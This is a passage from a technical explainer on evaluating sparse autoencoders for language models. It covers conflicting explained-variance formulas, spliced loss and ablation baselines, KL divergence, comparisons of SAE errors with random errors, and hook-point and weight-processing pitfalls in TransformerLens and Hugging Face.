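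He used the residual stream after blocks 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M, with 4,096 and 16,384 clusters to match the number of latents in the SAEs. The SAEs came from the SAEBench suite, and he took their scores from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes SAE data and benchmark results. He checked that his code and SAEBench used the same corpus (OpenWebText) and context length (128 tokens), but warned that he might have missed some difference.

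Heimersheim first reported that clustering explained up to 90% of the variance and that only SAEs with an L0 above 100 matched it. This would have counted against SAEs, since a single cluster label apparently explained as much variance as more than 100 active latents. Josh Engels and Adam Karvonen then pointed out errors. In the corrected version, clustering explains 72–87% of the variance, about as much as basic SAEs but less than better ones, which often exceed 90%. Heimersheim now considers the result evidence neither for nor against SAEs, and describes it as a weekend experiment that he did not vet to the standard of a paper.

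He made what he calls a minor error, not subtracting the mean when calculating variance, and a major one, using a different definition of explained variance from the one used for the SAE scores. His log gives the K-means scores on a million tokens with and without the mean subtraction. The last column, computed from the log, shows how much the unexplained fraction grew.

| Layer | Clusters | Uncentred | Centred | Growth in FVU |
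|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4,096 | 0.8887 | 0.8568 | ×1.29 |
| 3 | 16,384 | 0.9020 | 0.8740 | ×1.29 |
| 4 | 4,096 | 0.8044 | 0.7197 | ×1.43 |
| 4 | 16,384 | 0.8261 | 0.7509 | ×1.43 |

At each layer, the growth is the same for both numbers of clusters, as the formula for uncentred variance predicts. This growth implies that $\lVert\mu\rVert^2$ is about 29% of the variance at layer 3 and 43% at layer 4. On the uncentred formula, a predictor that always output the mean would have scored 22% at layer 3 and 30% at layer 4.

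The centred scores run from 0.7197 to 0.8740, which matches the corrected range of 72–87%. The mean subtraction therefore accounts for the whole change in the K-means scores, and the mismatch of definitions must have affected the SAE scores. His K-means scores already used the ratio of totals, while the SAE scores on Neuronpedia used the per-token average, so putting everything on the ratio of totals changed only the SAE scores.

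The correction from "90%" to "72–87%" is not the effect of switching FVU formulas. Calling the centring error "minor" is also generous at layer 4, where it accounted for 8.5 points with 4,096 clusters. But it is reasonable to call the FVU definition the major error, because it had made clustering look better than most of the SAEs.

Heimersheim redrew his graph using the per-token average throughout, and the SAE scores matched those on Neuronpedia, which is good evidence that the definition was responsible.

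### Whether the per-token average is a bug

When Heimersheim publicised the two definitions, he wrote that both SAEBench and SAELens, a widely used library for training and evaluating SAEs, used the per-token average. One commenter replied that this had to be a bug, arguing that the result isn't a fraction of the variance and that the denominators can easily be zero or close to it.

Heimersheim also prefers the ratio of totals. He and Lucius Bushnaq could not think of a natural quantity that the per-token average corresponds to. But his impression was that people regarded the two formulas as alternative definitions, rather than thinking one was correct and the other a mistake.

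One reader in the discussion thought that the SAELens evaluation file summed the numerator and the denominator separately, which would make the metric a ratio of totals. Heimersheim explained that the sum runs over the entries of each vector, not over the tokens. The code then divides to get one ratio per token, and a later line averages these ratios. The reader conceded the point. Skimming the code for a sum and a division can therefore give the wrong answer, because the formula depends on the axis of each sum and the order of the operations.

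An advantage of the per-token average is that it gives every token's relative error equal weight. In the ratio of totals, a few tokens with enormous activations can dominate, as the first token of a sequence often does. But tokens close to the mean activation can dominate the per-token average, as the example above showed, and there is no obvious reason to care most about those tokens.

The stronger objection is to the name, because readers will take "explained variance" to mean $R^2$ and compare it with baselines that other software has scored as $R^2$. Heimersheim made this mistake, and calling the quantity "mean relative squared error" would have prevented it. The near-zero denominators seem to be a smaller problem in practice. If tokens very close to the mean had been common in the Pythia-70M data, their huge ratios would probably have disrupted the rough proportionality he found.

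### Which library uses which formula

At the time of Heimersheim's comparison, both SAEBench and SAELens used the per-token average. He contacted the SAEBench developers about a code change that would replace it or offer both versions, and expected to do the same for SAELens. If the developers made the change, two people who both ran SAEBench could have used different formulas, so a score labelled "explained variance" is hard to interpret without knowing which version of the code produced it.

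The copy of *dictionary_learning* in Pach and colleagues' repository computes explained variance differently from both formulas that Heimersheim compared. For each batch, it computes the variance of each entry of $x - \hat{x}$ and of $x$ around its batch mean and sums each set of variances over the entries. It then divides the residual total by the total for $x$, subtracts the result from one, and averages these scores over the batches. *Comparison of Variational Methods in SAEs* gives the same ratio of summed variances.

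The library's test checks for an explained variance of 0.958 for the TopK SAE and 0.899 for the ReLU SAE, and it fails if any score differs from its expected value by 0.01 or more. This protects users against accidental changes to the library's formula, but it doesn't check whether another library uses the same formula.

Marks and colleagues define MSE loss in their README but leave it out of the results tables there. The tables instead report "Variance Explained (%)", and the README has no formula for it.

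A small artificial dataset can show which formula a given version uses, with no need to read the code. One such dataset has six activations with two entries each: $(\pm1, 0)$, $(\pm10, 0)$ and $(0, \pm1)$. Their reconstructions are $(\pm0.293, 0)$, $(\pm7.764, 0)$ and $(0, \pm0.293)$, with matching signs, which gives squared errors of 0.5, 5 and 0.5. The first run scores all six in one batch. The second run adds $(3, 0)$ to the reconstructions only, and the third adds $(10, 0)$ to both the original activations and the unshifted reconstructions.

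| Formula for explained variance | Original | Offset in reconstructions | Both shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of totals, centred | 94.1% | 67.6% | 94.1% |
| Ratio of totals, uncentred | 94.1% | 67.6% | 98.5% |
| Ratio of totals, residual variance | 94.1% | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| Per-token average | 65.0% | −538% | 65.0% |
| Per-dimension average | 72.3% | 58.9% | 72.3% |
| Per-dimension average, residual variance | 72.3% | 72.3% | 72.3% |

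Each formula gives a different row. The copied *dictionary_learning* code should produce the third row, the SAELens and SAEBench code that Heimersheim described should produce the fourth, and the default TorchMetrics function should produce the last. An evaluator can test whether a library averages over batches by splitting a larger sample into batches of different sizes and checking whether the score changes.

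## Language model loss after substituting the reconstruction

Explained variance measures only the size of the SAE's errors. The spliced loss measures how much those errors affect the language model's predictions.

### Computing the spliced loss

The evaluator runs the model twice on the same tokens. The first run leaves the model unchanged and gives its ordinary average loss, $\mathrm{CE}_{\text{intact}}$. In the second run, the hook replaces each activation $x_t$ with its reconstruction $\hat{x}_t$, and the average loss is the spliced loss, $\mathrm{CE}_{\text{SAE}}$.

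Substituting the reconstruction changes nothing before the hook point, so the SAE receives the same activations as in a test of explained variance. But with SAEs at two layers at once, the later SAE encodes activations that the earlier one has distorted.

Evaluators usually replace the activations at all positions, sometimes leaving out special tokens. Later attention layers read from earlier positions, so the prediction at position 100 can depend on 100 reconstructions. Replacing only some positions is a milder test and can give very different results. *Line of Sight* (2025) describes SAEs for a model that handles both images and text. Replacing the activations of image tokens slightly lowered the model's accuracy on questions about pictures. Replacing activations at all positions reduced accuracy to near chance and made the model's answers incoherent. The paper attributes this to training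 the SAEs mainly on image captions and then testing them on multiple-choice questions. Two groups could evaluate these SAEs on the same benchmark and reach opposite conclusions because they replaced different positions.

### Loss increase and loss recovered

The simplest way to report the result is the loss increase:

$$\Delta\mathrm{CE} = \mathrm{CE}_{\text{SAE}} - \mathrm{CE}_{\text{intact}}.$$

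For Bloom's layer 7 SAE on GPT-2 small, this is $3.45 - 3.3 = 0.15$.

Computing loss recovered requires a third run, in which the evaluator ablates the activation to get the baseline loss, $\mathrm{CE}_{\text{abl}}$. *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) lists runs with the original activations, with the reconstructions and, for the ablation, with zeros at the target layer.

Two widely used papers write the score differently. In their paper on Gated SAEs, Rajamanoharan and colleagues subtract the normalised damage from one:

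$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{CE}_{\text{SAE}} - \mathrm{CE}_{\text{intact}}}{\mathrm{CE}_{\text{abl}} - \mathrm{CE}_{\text{intact}}}.$$

In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues measure the distance from the ablated model:

$$\frac{\mathrm{CE}_{\text{SAE}} - \mathrm{CE}_{\text{abl}}}{\mathrm{CE}_{\text{intact}} - \mathrm{CE}_{\text{abl}}}.$$

Putting the Gated SAE formula over a common denominator gives

$$\frac{(\mathrm{CE}_{\text{abl}} - \mathrm{CE}_{\text{intact}}) - (\mathrm{CE}_{\text{SAE}} - \mathrm{CE}_{\text{intact}})}{\mathrm{CE}_{\text{abl}} - \mathrm{CE}_{\text{intact}}} = \frac{\mathrm{CE}_{\text{abl}} - \mathrm{CE}_{\text{SAE}}}{\mathrm{CE}_{\text{abl}} - \mathrm{CE}_{\text{intact}}},$$

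which is the SAEBench formula with the signs of the numerator and denominator reversed. The two are therefore identical, and unlike with explained variance, the choice of formula can't explain a disagreement. The ablation baseline can.

The table below shows this for an intact loss of 3.3 and two assumed baseline losses, 10 and 6. The first three spliced losses come from Bloom's published table. The last two are Marks's results on longer text, one for layer 7 on OpenWebText and one for layer 1 in his first run. The third column gives the typical probability of the correct next token, which is 3.7% for the intact model.

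| Spliced loss | Loss increase | Correct token | Recovered, baseline 10 | Recovered, baseline 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.32 | 0.02 | 3.6% | 99.7% | 99.3% |
| 3.45 | 0.15 | 3.2% | 97.8% | 94.4% |
| 3.57 | 0.27 | 2.8% | 96.0% | 90.0% |
| 4.38 | 1.08 | 1.3% | 83.9% | 60.0% |
| 5.95 | 2.65 | 0.26% | 60.4% | 1.9% |

At a spliced loss of 4.38, the model gives the correct token about a third of its usual probability, yet the SAE recovers 84% of the loss against the higher baseline. At a spliced loss of 5.95, the same SAE recovers either most of the loss or almost none of it, depending on the baseline.

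The unrecovered part is $\Delta\mathrm{CE}$ divided by the gap between the ablated and intact losses. Switching from a baseline with an ablated loss of 10 to one with a loss of 6 shrinks that gap from 6.7 to 2.7, which multiplies the unrecovered part by 2.48 for every SAE in the table. This doesn't change the ranking of SAEs at one hook point on one corpus, but the gap varies across layers and models, so rankings across them can change.

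Readers can convert loss recovered back into a loss increase if they have the intact and ablated losses, but not if the paper gives only the percentage.

### Zero ablation and mean ablation

Both the Gated SAE paper and SAEBench use zero ablation, which replaces each activation with a vector of zeros. The residual stream carries everything the model has computed about the text so far, including which token is at each position. Zeroing it at every position removes the information that later blocks need to distinguish positions, so the model makes the same prediction everywhere, whatever the text. In a model without bias terms, the zeros persist through to the output and every token gets the same probability, so the loss is the natural logarithm of the vocabulary size, or 10.8 for 50,000 tokens.

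An SAE has to preserve very little to achieve a lower loss than a model that has no information about the text, so most usable SAEs score within a few points of 100%. With a baseline loss of 10, the scores of Bloom's best and worst layers in the table differ by less than 4 points, although the loss increase is more than ten times as large for the worst layer.

Zeroing the output of a single MLP raises the loss much less than zeroing the residual stream, because the rest of the residual stream is left intact. Suppose zeroing the MLP output raises the loss from 3.3 to 3.5, and an SAE for this output has a spliced loss of 3.35. The SAE recovers 75% of the loss. A residual stream SAE with a spliced loss of 3.45 recovers 97.8% against a baseline of 10, even though it raises the loss three times as much.

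Mean ablation replaces each activation with the average activation instead. *SharedSAE* (2026) uses the mean vector of the dataset, so a score of 0 means that substituting the reconstruction gives the same loss as substituting that vector. This matches explained variance, which is also 0 for an SAE that always outputs the mean. Under zero ablation, such an SAE may look partly successful. If zero ablation gave a loss of 10 and mean ablation a loss of 8, the SAE would recover 30% of the loss even though its output contains no information about the text.

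Mean ablation is the better choice for this reason, but in the residual stream it only partly fixes the compression. The mean vector is the same at every position, so the model still makes one fixed prediction for all text. The best fixed prediction is the overall frequency of each token, so the ablated loss can't fall below the entropy of those frequencies. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that entropy is probably above 6, so a baseline as low as 6 would require an ablation that preserves some information about the text.

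Researchers have also used "loss recovered" for a scale that doesn't involve ablation. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) adds parts of the SAE's error back to its reconstruction and reports the percentage of loss recovered relative to the plain reconstruction, so the SAE itself scores 0.

### KL divergence

The spliced loss depends only on the probability of the token that actually came next. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole distribution. If $P(v)$ is the probability that the intact model gives to token $v$ and $Q(v)$ is the probability after the substitution, then at one position

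$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_v P(v)\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)},$$

and the evaluator averages this over positions. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The loss increase can be negative, since a faulty reconstruction sometimes happens to make the correct token more likely.

The two measures are closely related. If $R(v)$ is the probability that $v$ really comes next in text of this kind, the expected loss increase is

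$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta\mathrm{CE}] = \sum_v R(v)\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}.$$

This is the formula for KL divergence with $R$ in place of the first $P$. The two quantities are equal in expectation if the model's probabilities match the real ones, but they can differ wherever the model is wrong.

KL divergence also depends on the order of the two distributions. With two possible tokens, $P = (0.9, 0.1)$ and $Q = (0.5, 0.5)$, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)$ is 0.37 but $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P)$ is 0.51. *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological* (Gurnee, 2024) puts the intact distribution first, while the training objective in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (Karvonen, 2025) puts the spliced distribution first. The difference may only be notation, because PyTorch's KL function also takes the approximation as its first argument but computes $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)$.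 Anyone reproducing a published KL value should check which direction the code computes.

### Why explained variance and spliced loss can disagree

For a small error $e$ in one activation, the KL divergence is approximately

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,e^{\top}F\,e,$$

where the matrix $F$ (the Fisher information) describes how strongly the model's predictions react to a change in each direction. The squared error is $e^{\top}e$, which gives every direction the same weight. The two measures would always agree only if the model were equally sensitive in all directions.

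Suppose that activations vary in two directions, with a variance of 100 in one and 1 in the other, and that later blocks use only the low-variance direction. One SAE perfectly reconstructs only the high-variance direction. It explains 99% of the variance but removes everything the later blocks use. Another SAE reconstructs the low-variance direction perfectly and misses a tenth of the variance in the other, so it explains only 90% of the total, but the model's predictions don't change.

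Real models are also much more sensitive to changes in some activation directions than in others. *Shaped SAEs* (Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow, 2026) estimated this sensitivity for Gemma-2-2B by averaging a Jacobian over 1,000 prompts. The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives that relates small changes in the activation at one layer to changes in the final residual stream. At layer 12, a small number of the 2,304 directions account for most of the downstream effect. The paper calls the least influential directions "quiet" but cautions that they may still matter in particular contexts, which averaging can hide.

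Training experiments show that an SAE can trade accuracy in reconstructing activations for accuracy in preserving the model's output. End-to-end SAEs are trained to preserve the output distribution, and Lee and Heimersheim (2024) note in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* that they generally have a high squared error and a low KL divergence. Their ranking against ordinary SAEs would therefore depend on which measure is used.

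Karvonen found that brief fine-tuning reduced the loss increase from ordinary SAEs by 20–50%. He trained SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M on squared error, then fine-tuned them on a combination of squared error and KL divergence for the last 25 million tokens, which is 0.5–10% of a typical training run. He also tried small trainable corrections, called adapters, and found that combining them with the fine-tuning added little. A rank-2 adapter, which can change the output in only two directions, gave more than half of the benefit. Karvonen takes this as a sign that SAEs trained on squared error share an easily corrected source of error.

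However, a lower spliced loss doesn't guarantee more useful latents. On SAEBench's other tests, fine-tuning raised ReLU SAEs' scores on sparse probing, which checks whether single latents match known concepts, but lowered their scores on a test that switches off latents to remove a spurious correlation from a classifier.

An evaluator can still learn a good deal from the size of the error. Engels and colleagues split the errors of Gemma 2 9B SAEs into a part that a linear function of the activation can predict and a remainder. They then added each part back to the reconstruction and measured how much the loss improved. Each part contributed roughly in proportion to its size, though the linear part perhaps contributed slightly more. This suggests that explained variance is a decent rough guide to spliced loss among SAEs of the same kind at the same layer. The cases where it fails badly involve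 different training objectives or, as in Marks's replication, SAEs used outside their training conditions.

### SAE errors and random errors of equal size

In March 2024, Wes Gurnee tested whether an SAE's error does more damage than a random error of the same size. For each activation $x$, he measured the distance to the SAE's reconstruction, $\epsilon = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert$. He then substituted a random point at the same distance from $x$ and compared the effect with that of substituting the reconstruction. Both substitutions have the same squared error, so they explain the same amount of variance by any of the usual formulas.

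Gurnee used Bloom's residual stream SAEs for GPT-2 small and about 2 million tokens in sequences of 128. He replaced the activations at all positions, one layer at a time. At every layer, the KL divergence was higher with the SAE's reconstruction than with the random point (2.2 to 4.5 times as high), and so was the loss increase (about 2 to 4 times as high). Bloom had trained the SAEs on sequences of the same length, so the deterioration on long text that misled Marks can't explain the gap.

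He then ruled out several simple explanations:

- **Shrinkage from the L1 penalty.** Gurnee kept the original direction of each activation and changed only its length to match the reconstruction's, and the KL divergence was almost 0.
- **Errors that build up across positions.** An SAE may make similar errors at many positions, whereas random errors are independent. When he replaced only the activation at token 32, the SAE still caused more than twice the KL divergence at that token, and nearly always at the next one.
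- **A few extreme tokens.** The whole distribution of KL values was higher for the SAE, so outliers were not driving the average.

The damage varied widely between tokens. Gurnee drew 500 random points for each of several activations at layer 6 and found that many reconstructions did about as much damage as a typical random point, while many others did far more. Token frequency did not correlate with the gap. For SAEs trained on attention outputs, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7.

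Gurnee called these errors pathological but said he didn't know the cause. He suggested, among other explanations, that the random points were a poor comparison. He imagined a space of 1,000 dimensions, 500 of which have little effect on the model's output. Random noise spreads over all 1,000, so half of its squared length lies in those 500. An error of the same length confined to the other 500 would cause about twice the KL divergence, if both errors are small and the output is equally sensitive to each of the dimensions that matter. By the same reasoning, a ratio of 4.5 would require about 78% of the dimensions to have little effect.

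He also suggested that sparsity might be to blame. GPT-2 small's position embeddings occupy about 20 dimensions, so an SAE might need 20 active latents just to represent a token's position, and a sparsity penalty might cause it to drop some of that information. Another possibility was that the model represents some information nonlinearly and SAEs can't reconstruct it well.

A commenter argued that the result might count in favour of SAEs. Later layers read the activation along particular directions, and a random vector in a high-dimensional space is nearly perpendicular to all of them. If the SAE has learned the directions that the model uses, any mistake in a latent's value moves the activation along one of those directions and has a large effect. Gurnee found this plausible but thought the wide variation between tokens suggested something more complicated. If the argument were right, SAE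 reconstructions would consistently be among the worst points at their distance from the original activation, but many were not.

Lee and Heimersheim reran the experiment with more realistic errors. They generated random activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones, took the difference between two of them, and moved the original activation in that direction. They also tried the difference between two real activations. Both kinds of error lie mostly in directions along which activations vary. An earlier study had moved each activation towards another activation, which does extra damage because it partly subtracts the original.

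With purely random directions, Lee and Heimersheim got the same result as Gurnee. With either realistic baseline, the KL divergence was generally much closer to the SAE's, and at layer 6 it was nearly the same for SAEs with a range of L0 values. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found that GPT-2 reacts more to changes towards activations it would really produce than to changes in random directions, which supports the same explanation.

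Engels and colleagues summarise the follow-up work as showing that the effect disappears with the better baseline. This is a little too strong, because Lee and Heimersheim found considerable variation between layers that they did not explain. But most of the gap does seem to come from the choice of random errors, so "pathological" was probably the wrong word. The result is still modest for SAEs, because their errors do about as much harm as an arbitrary mixture of real activations of the same size, and a method that preserved what the model uses should do less harm. End-to-end SAEs did less harm in Lee and Heimersheim's tests, as long as the error was not too large.

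### Whether to aim for low KL divergence or low loss

Gurnee recommended KL divergence over loss recovered because a faithful reconstruction should preserve the probabilities of all tokens. Suppose the intact model gives the correct token a probability of 0.2 and two wrong tokens, A and B, probabilities of 0.7 and 0.05. Substituting the reconstruction swaps the probabilities of A and B and leaves the rest unchanged. The loss is 1.61 in both cases, so loss recovered is 100%, but the KL divergence is 1.72 because the probabilities of A and B changed.

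A commenter under the post questioned whether SAEs need to be that faithful. If the substitution makes the correct token much less likely, the SAE has probably lost something the model computes for a reason. Changes among the wrong tokens could be noise that isn't worth explaining. The commenter was undecided, though, because researchers may also want to understand a model that is confidently wrong, and then it matters if the SAE changes which mistake the model makes.

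The reply was that KL divergence already plays down most of the noise. It weights each token by the intact model's probability, so changes among very unlikely tokens barely count. This seems a good answer for evaluation, because the commenter's worry applies mainly to likely tokens, and a change there usually affects what the model would write. The loss increase does have one advantage over KL divergence, because researchers can compare it with the difference in loss between a larger and a smaller language model.

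An evaluator can get both numbers from the intact and spliced runs, so there is no need to choose between them. The choice matters more in training, where Karvonen warns against using KL divergence alone. Different activations can lead to the same prediction, so an SAE trained only to match the model's output may produce reconstructions that work well but aren't close to the original activations. He therefore keeps squared error in the objective and rescales the KL term at every batch so that the two terms contribute equally.

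## Hook points and loading the autoencoder

To compute explained variance or spliced loss, an evaluator needs the right activation $x$ and the right function from $x$ to $\hat{x}$. Library code supplies both, but its defaults differ across libraries and versions. A mistake rarely stops the program, because an SAE will encode any vector of the right width. Instead, the scores come out worse, and the evaluator attributes them to the SAE.

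### Where an SAE can attach

A block of GPT-2 small takes the residual stream $r_{\text{pre}}$ and computes

$$a = \mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{LN}_1(r_{\text{pre}})), \quad r_{\text{mid}} = r_{\text{pre}} + a, \quad m = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}_2(r_{\text{mid}})), \quad r_{\text{post}} = r_{\text{mid}} + m.$$

LN is layer normalisation, which centres and rescales a vector before it enters a layer. The attention layer also has an internal hook point at $z$, the joined outputs of the attention heads. Each head produces a short vector, and a matrix $W_O$ projects $z$ to the width of the residual stream, so $a = zW_O + b_O$.

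TransformerLens has two sets of names for these hook points. The older names describe the quantity, and the newer ones use `hook_in` and `hook_out` for every component. The table follows TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* but omits the `blocks.{i}.` prefix.

| Place | Vector | Older name | Newer name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stream before the block | $r_{\text{pre}}$ | `hook_resid_pre` | `hook_in` |
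| Head outputs before projection | $z$ | `attn.hook_z` | `attn.o.hook_in` |
| Attention output after projection | $a$ | `hook_attn_out` | `attn.hook_out` |
| Stream between attention and MLP | $r_{\text{mid}}$ | `hook_resid_mid` | `attn.hook_out` |
| MLP output | $m$ | `hook_mlp_out` | `mlp.hook_out` |
| Stream after the block | $r_{\text{post}}$ | `hook_resid_post` | `hook_out` |

The documentation lists `attn.hook_out` as the new name for both $a$ and $r_{\text{mid}}$, but it can't be both, since they differ by $r_{\text{pre}}$. An evaluator who needs $r_{\text{mid}}$ can compute $r_{\text{post}} - m$ and compare it with the hook's output.

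In GPT-2 small, all six vectors have 768 entries (12 heads with 64 entries each), so attaching an SAE to the wrong one produces no error message. A loose description can lead to this mistake. *Normalizing Sparse Autoencoders* describes training on "residual states", but its settings table gives the hook point as `blocks.{layer}.hook_mlp_out`, which is the MLP output. Someone who followed the text would feed those SAEs the residual stream.

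Gemma 2 makes another hook error easy because it also normalises the output of each attention layer and each MLP before adding it to the stream. Lieberum and colleagues trained their attention SAEs on the joined head outputs, before both the projection and this normalisation, but trained their MLP SAEs on the normalised output. A hook on the MLP module reads the vector before this normalisation. That vector has the right width but the wrong scale, and no constant factor can correct it because the normalisation divides each token's vector by its own size. The MLP SAE needs the vector $m$ that the block adds to the stream, so the evaluator can check that $r_{\text{mid}} + m = r_{\text{post}}$.

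### Numbering the layers

A model with 12 blocks has 13 versions of the residual stream, which are the embeddings and the stream after each block. The stream before block 1 is the stream after block 0, so most of these vectors have two names in TransformerLens. Hugging Face's transformers library, which most researchers use to run open models, adds a third name. It can return a list called `hidden_states`, which the *Transformers documentation* describes as the output of each layer plus the initial embedding output. Entry 0 is the embeddings, so the stream after block $i$ is entry $i+1$. TransformerLens' *Debugging Numerical Divergence* gives the same mapping.

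"Layer 7" therefore refers to different entries for two well-known sets of SAEs:

| SAE | Hook point | Same vector | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom's layer 7, GPT-2 small | `blocks.7.hook_resid_pre` | `blocks.6.hook_resid_post` | `hidden_states[7]` |
| Gemma Scope layer 7 | `blocks.7.hook_resid_post` | `blocks.8.hook_resid_pre` | `hidden_states[8]` |

Code that reads entry 7 for both SAEs will score Bloom's correctly but give the Gemma Scope SAE activations from one block too early. A full hook name removes the ambiguity. Neuronpedia's *6-RES-JB* lists `blocks.6.hook_resid_pre` for Bloom's layer 6 SAE, along with the corpus, the data type and the context length of 128 that Bloom's original release post omitted.

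In Hugging Face's GPT-2 code, the last entry of the list is not the residual stream. GPT-2 applies one more layer normalisation after its last block, and the entry is taken after that step. *Last layer hidden state*, a question on Hugging Face's forum, is about this ordering. To check another model, the evaluator can multiply the last entry by the unembedding matrix, which turns the normalised final vector into logits (token scores before conversion to probabilities). If the result matches the model's own logits, the entry is already normalised.

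An off-by-one error has different symptoms depending on whether it affects reading, writing or both. If the code reads and writes at the same wrong place, the SAE encodes a neighbouring layer's activations. It may still reconstruct them passably, because adjacent streams differ by only one block's contribution, but explained variance, L0 and spliced loss all shift. If the code reads at the right place but writes one block later, explained variance is correct and only the spliced loss is wrong. For example, writing the stream from before block 7 over the stream after it removes block 7's contribution.

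If a hook reads activations at one point and writes them back at another, passing the original activations through it raises the loss above the intact model's. This test misses a hook that reads and writes at the same wrong point, because the model is then unchanged. To find that error, the evaluator can score the SAE at several neighbouring hook points. The correct one should give the highest explained variance and an L0 close to the published value. Nobody seems to have published how much an off-by-one error changes any of these metrics.

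The mistake can also be in a library's catalogue of SAEs. Safety CLI's *Sae-lens*, a copy of the SAELens changelog, describes a fix in version 4.0.5 as "last NP id fix, hopefully". Versions 4.0.8 and 4.0.9 corrected the layer recorded for newly added Gemma Scope SAEs. The branch names suggest that the errors were in the identifiers linking each SAE to its Neuronpedia page. Such an error would not change an evaluator's scores, but could lead the evaluator to compare them with another layer's page.

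### How TransformerLens changes the weights

TransformerLens can rewrite a model's weights while loading them, to make the model easier to interpret. The rewritten model makes the same predictions, but some of its activations are different. This is possible because of how layer normalisation works:

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = w \odot \frac{x-\bar{x}\mathbf{1}}{\sigma(x)} + b.$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the mean of the vector's entries, $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones, $\sigma(x)$ is the standard deviation of the entries, and $w$ and $b$ are a learned gain and bias. The next linear layer multiplies the result by a matrix $W$ and adds a bias $B$. Collecting the constants gives

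$$\mathrm{LN}(x)W + B = \frac{x-\bar{x}\mathbf{1}}{\sigma(x)}\,\big(\mathrm{diag}(w)\,W\big) + \big(bW + B\big).$$

The library can therefore fold the gain and bias into the linear layer, and the normalisation then only centres and rescales.

Every layer subtracts the mean entry $\bar{x}$ before reading the stream, so $\bar{x}$ never affects the model's output. TransformerLens can remove it by centring all the weights and biases that write to the stream, which makes $\bar{x}$ 0 everywhere. According to the library's notes, *further comments*, the stream effectively has one dimension fewer than its width.

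The library also removes the value biases and adds their projection to the output bias $b_O$. A head's output $z$ is a weighted average of value vectors, with weights that sum to 1, so removing the biases shifts $z$ by the same constant at every position.

TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* lists the corresponding options. The table below shows how each one affects the activations of a model with ordinary layer normalisation.

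| Option | Activations that change | Activations that stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| `fold_ln` | Inputs to attention and MLP, after normalisation | Residual stream, head outputs, layer outputs |
| `center_writing_weights` | Residual stream, attention output, MLP output | Head outputs before projection |
| `fold_value_biases` | Head outputs before projection | Attention output, residual stream |
| `center_unembed` | Logits | Everything before the logits |
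| `refactor_factored_attn_matrices` (off by default) | Queries, keys, head outputs before projection | Attention output, residual stream |

None of these options changes the intact model's loss. Centring the unembedding subtracts the same amount from every logit at a position, which leaves the log probabilities unchanged, according to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing module*. A correct intact loss is therefore no evidence that the SAE is receiving the activations it was trained on.

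For residual stream SAEs on GPT-2, the important option is `center_writing_weights`, which removes the mean entry from each activation vector. Suppose an SAE trained on centred activations leaves 6.3 of their total variance of 90 unexplained, or 7%. An evaluator then runs it on raw activations, whose mean entry varies around zero and adds 10 to the variance. If the latents respond as before, the SAE reconstructs none of the added variance, so the unexplained fraction rises to $16.3/100$ and explained variance falls from 93% to 83.7%. The spliced loss doesn't change, because every later layer subtracts the mean entry.

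In practice the latents will probably respond to the mean entry too, since the encoder can't learn how to treat it from centred training data. The loss would then rise as well, but nobody seems to have measured either effect. SAEs that use Gao and colleagues' preprocessing are unaffected, because it subtracts the mean entry from every vector.

This mismatch may account for part of the explained variance gap between Marks and Bloom. Bloom used TransformerLens, which centred activations by default at the time. If Marks used raw activations, his explained variance would have been lower even where the losses agreed. But Marks found that nnsight and TransformerLens gave identical activations, which should happen with GPT-2 only if he had turned off centring in TransformerLens. There is no record of how either of them loaded the model.

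To test for centring, the evaluator loads the model both ways and subtracts one residual stream vector from the other. If centring is the only difference, all 768 entries of the result are the same number. Head outputs should differ by the same vector at every position, because moving the value biases shifts them all equally.

Not every model allows these changes. Gemma 2 uses RMSNorm, which rescales without subtracting the mean, so centring the stream would change the predictions. It also passes its logits through a soft cap, a function that limits large values, so shifting the logits would change the predictions too. Lieberum and colleagues switch off both kinds of centring in their code for loading Gemma 2 2B, but keep the folding. Their transcoders, networks that predict an MLP's output from its input, need the folding because they were trained on normalised inputs with the gain removed.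 Their SAEs work the same with or without folding.

### Access through nnsight, Hugging Face and TransformerLens

An evaluator who uses plain Hugging Face code gets the model's original weights. The `hidden_states` list is enough to score reconstruction, but it contains only copies of the residual stream. To read other hook points or compute a spliced loss, the evaluator has to attach PyTorch hooks to the model's modules, whose names vary between model families. nnsight also uses the Hugging Face model, but lets the evaluator read and overwrite a module's input or output in a few lines. It keeps each model's own module names, while nnterp, a newer library built on nnsight, makes them uniform.

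TransformerLens used to replace the Hugging Face model with its own `HookedTransformer` class. This let the same analysis code run on every model, but it meant rebuilding each architecture by hand. Larson (2026), in *TransformerLens 3.0*, describes any divergence from the Hugging Face version as a latent source of bugs. He released version 3.0 in April 2026. It introduces `TransformerBridge`, which keeps the Hugging Face model, adds hooks around it, and supports 48 architectures.

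The change also reverses a default, since `HookedTransformer` folds and centres the weights on loading, while the bridge does so only if the user calls `enable_compatibility_mode()`. A script that moves from one to the other can therefore feed the SAE different activations even if the model, SAE and hook name stay the same. Larson also intends to remove `HookedTransformer` in the next major version, so people reproducing older GPT-2 scores will increasingly have to switch this processing on themselves. The processing alters the weights in place, so users must reload the model to recover the raw weights.

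Compatibility mode can also change where a hook reads. With it on, `hook_mlp_in` reads the residual stream before normalisation, as in `HookedTransformer`. The bridge's `mlp.hook_in` reads the input of the MLP module, which in GPT-2 comes after normalisation, even though the list of names treats `hook_mlp_in` as an older alias for `mlp.hook_in`. The difference matters mainly for transcoders. Passing `no_processing=True` gives the old names with the original weights.

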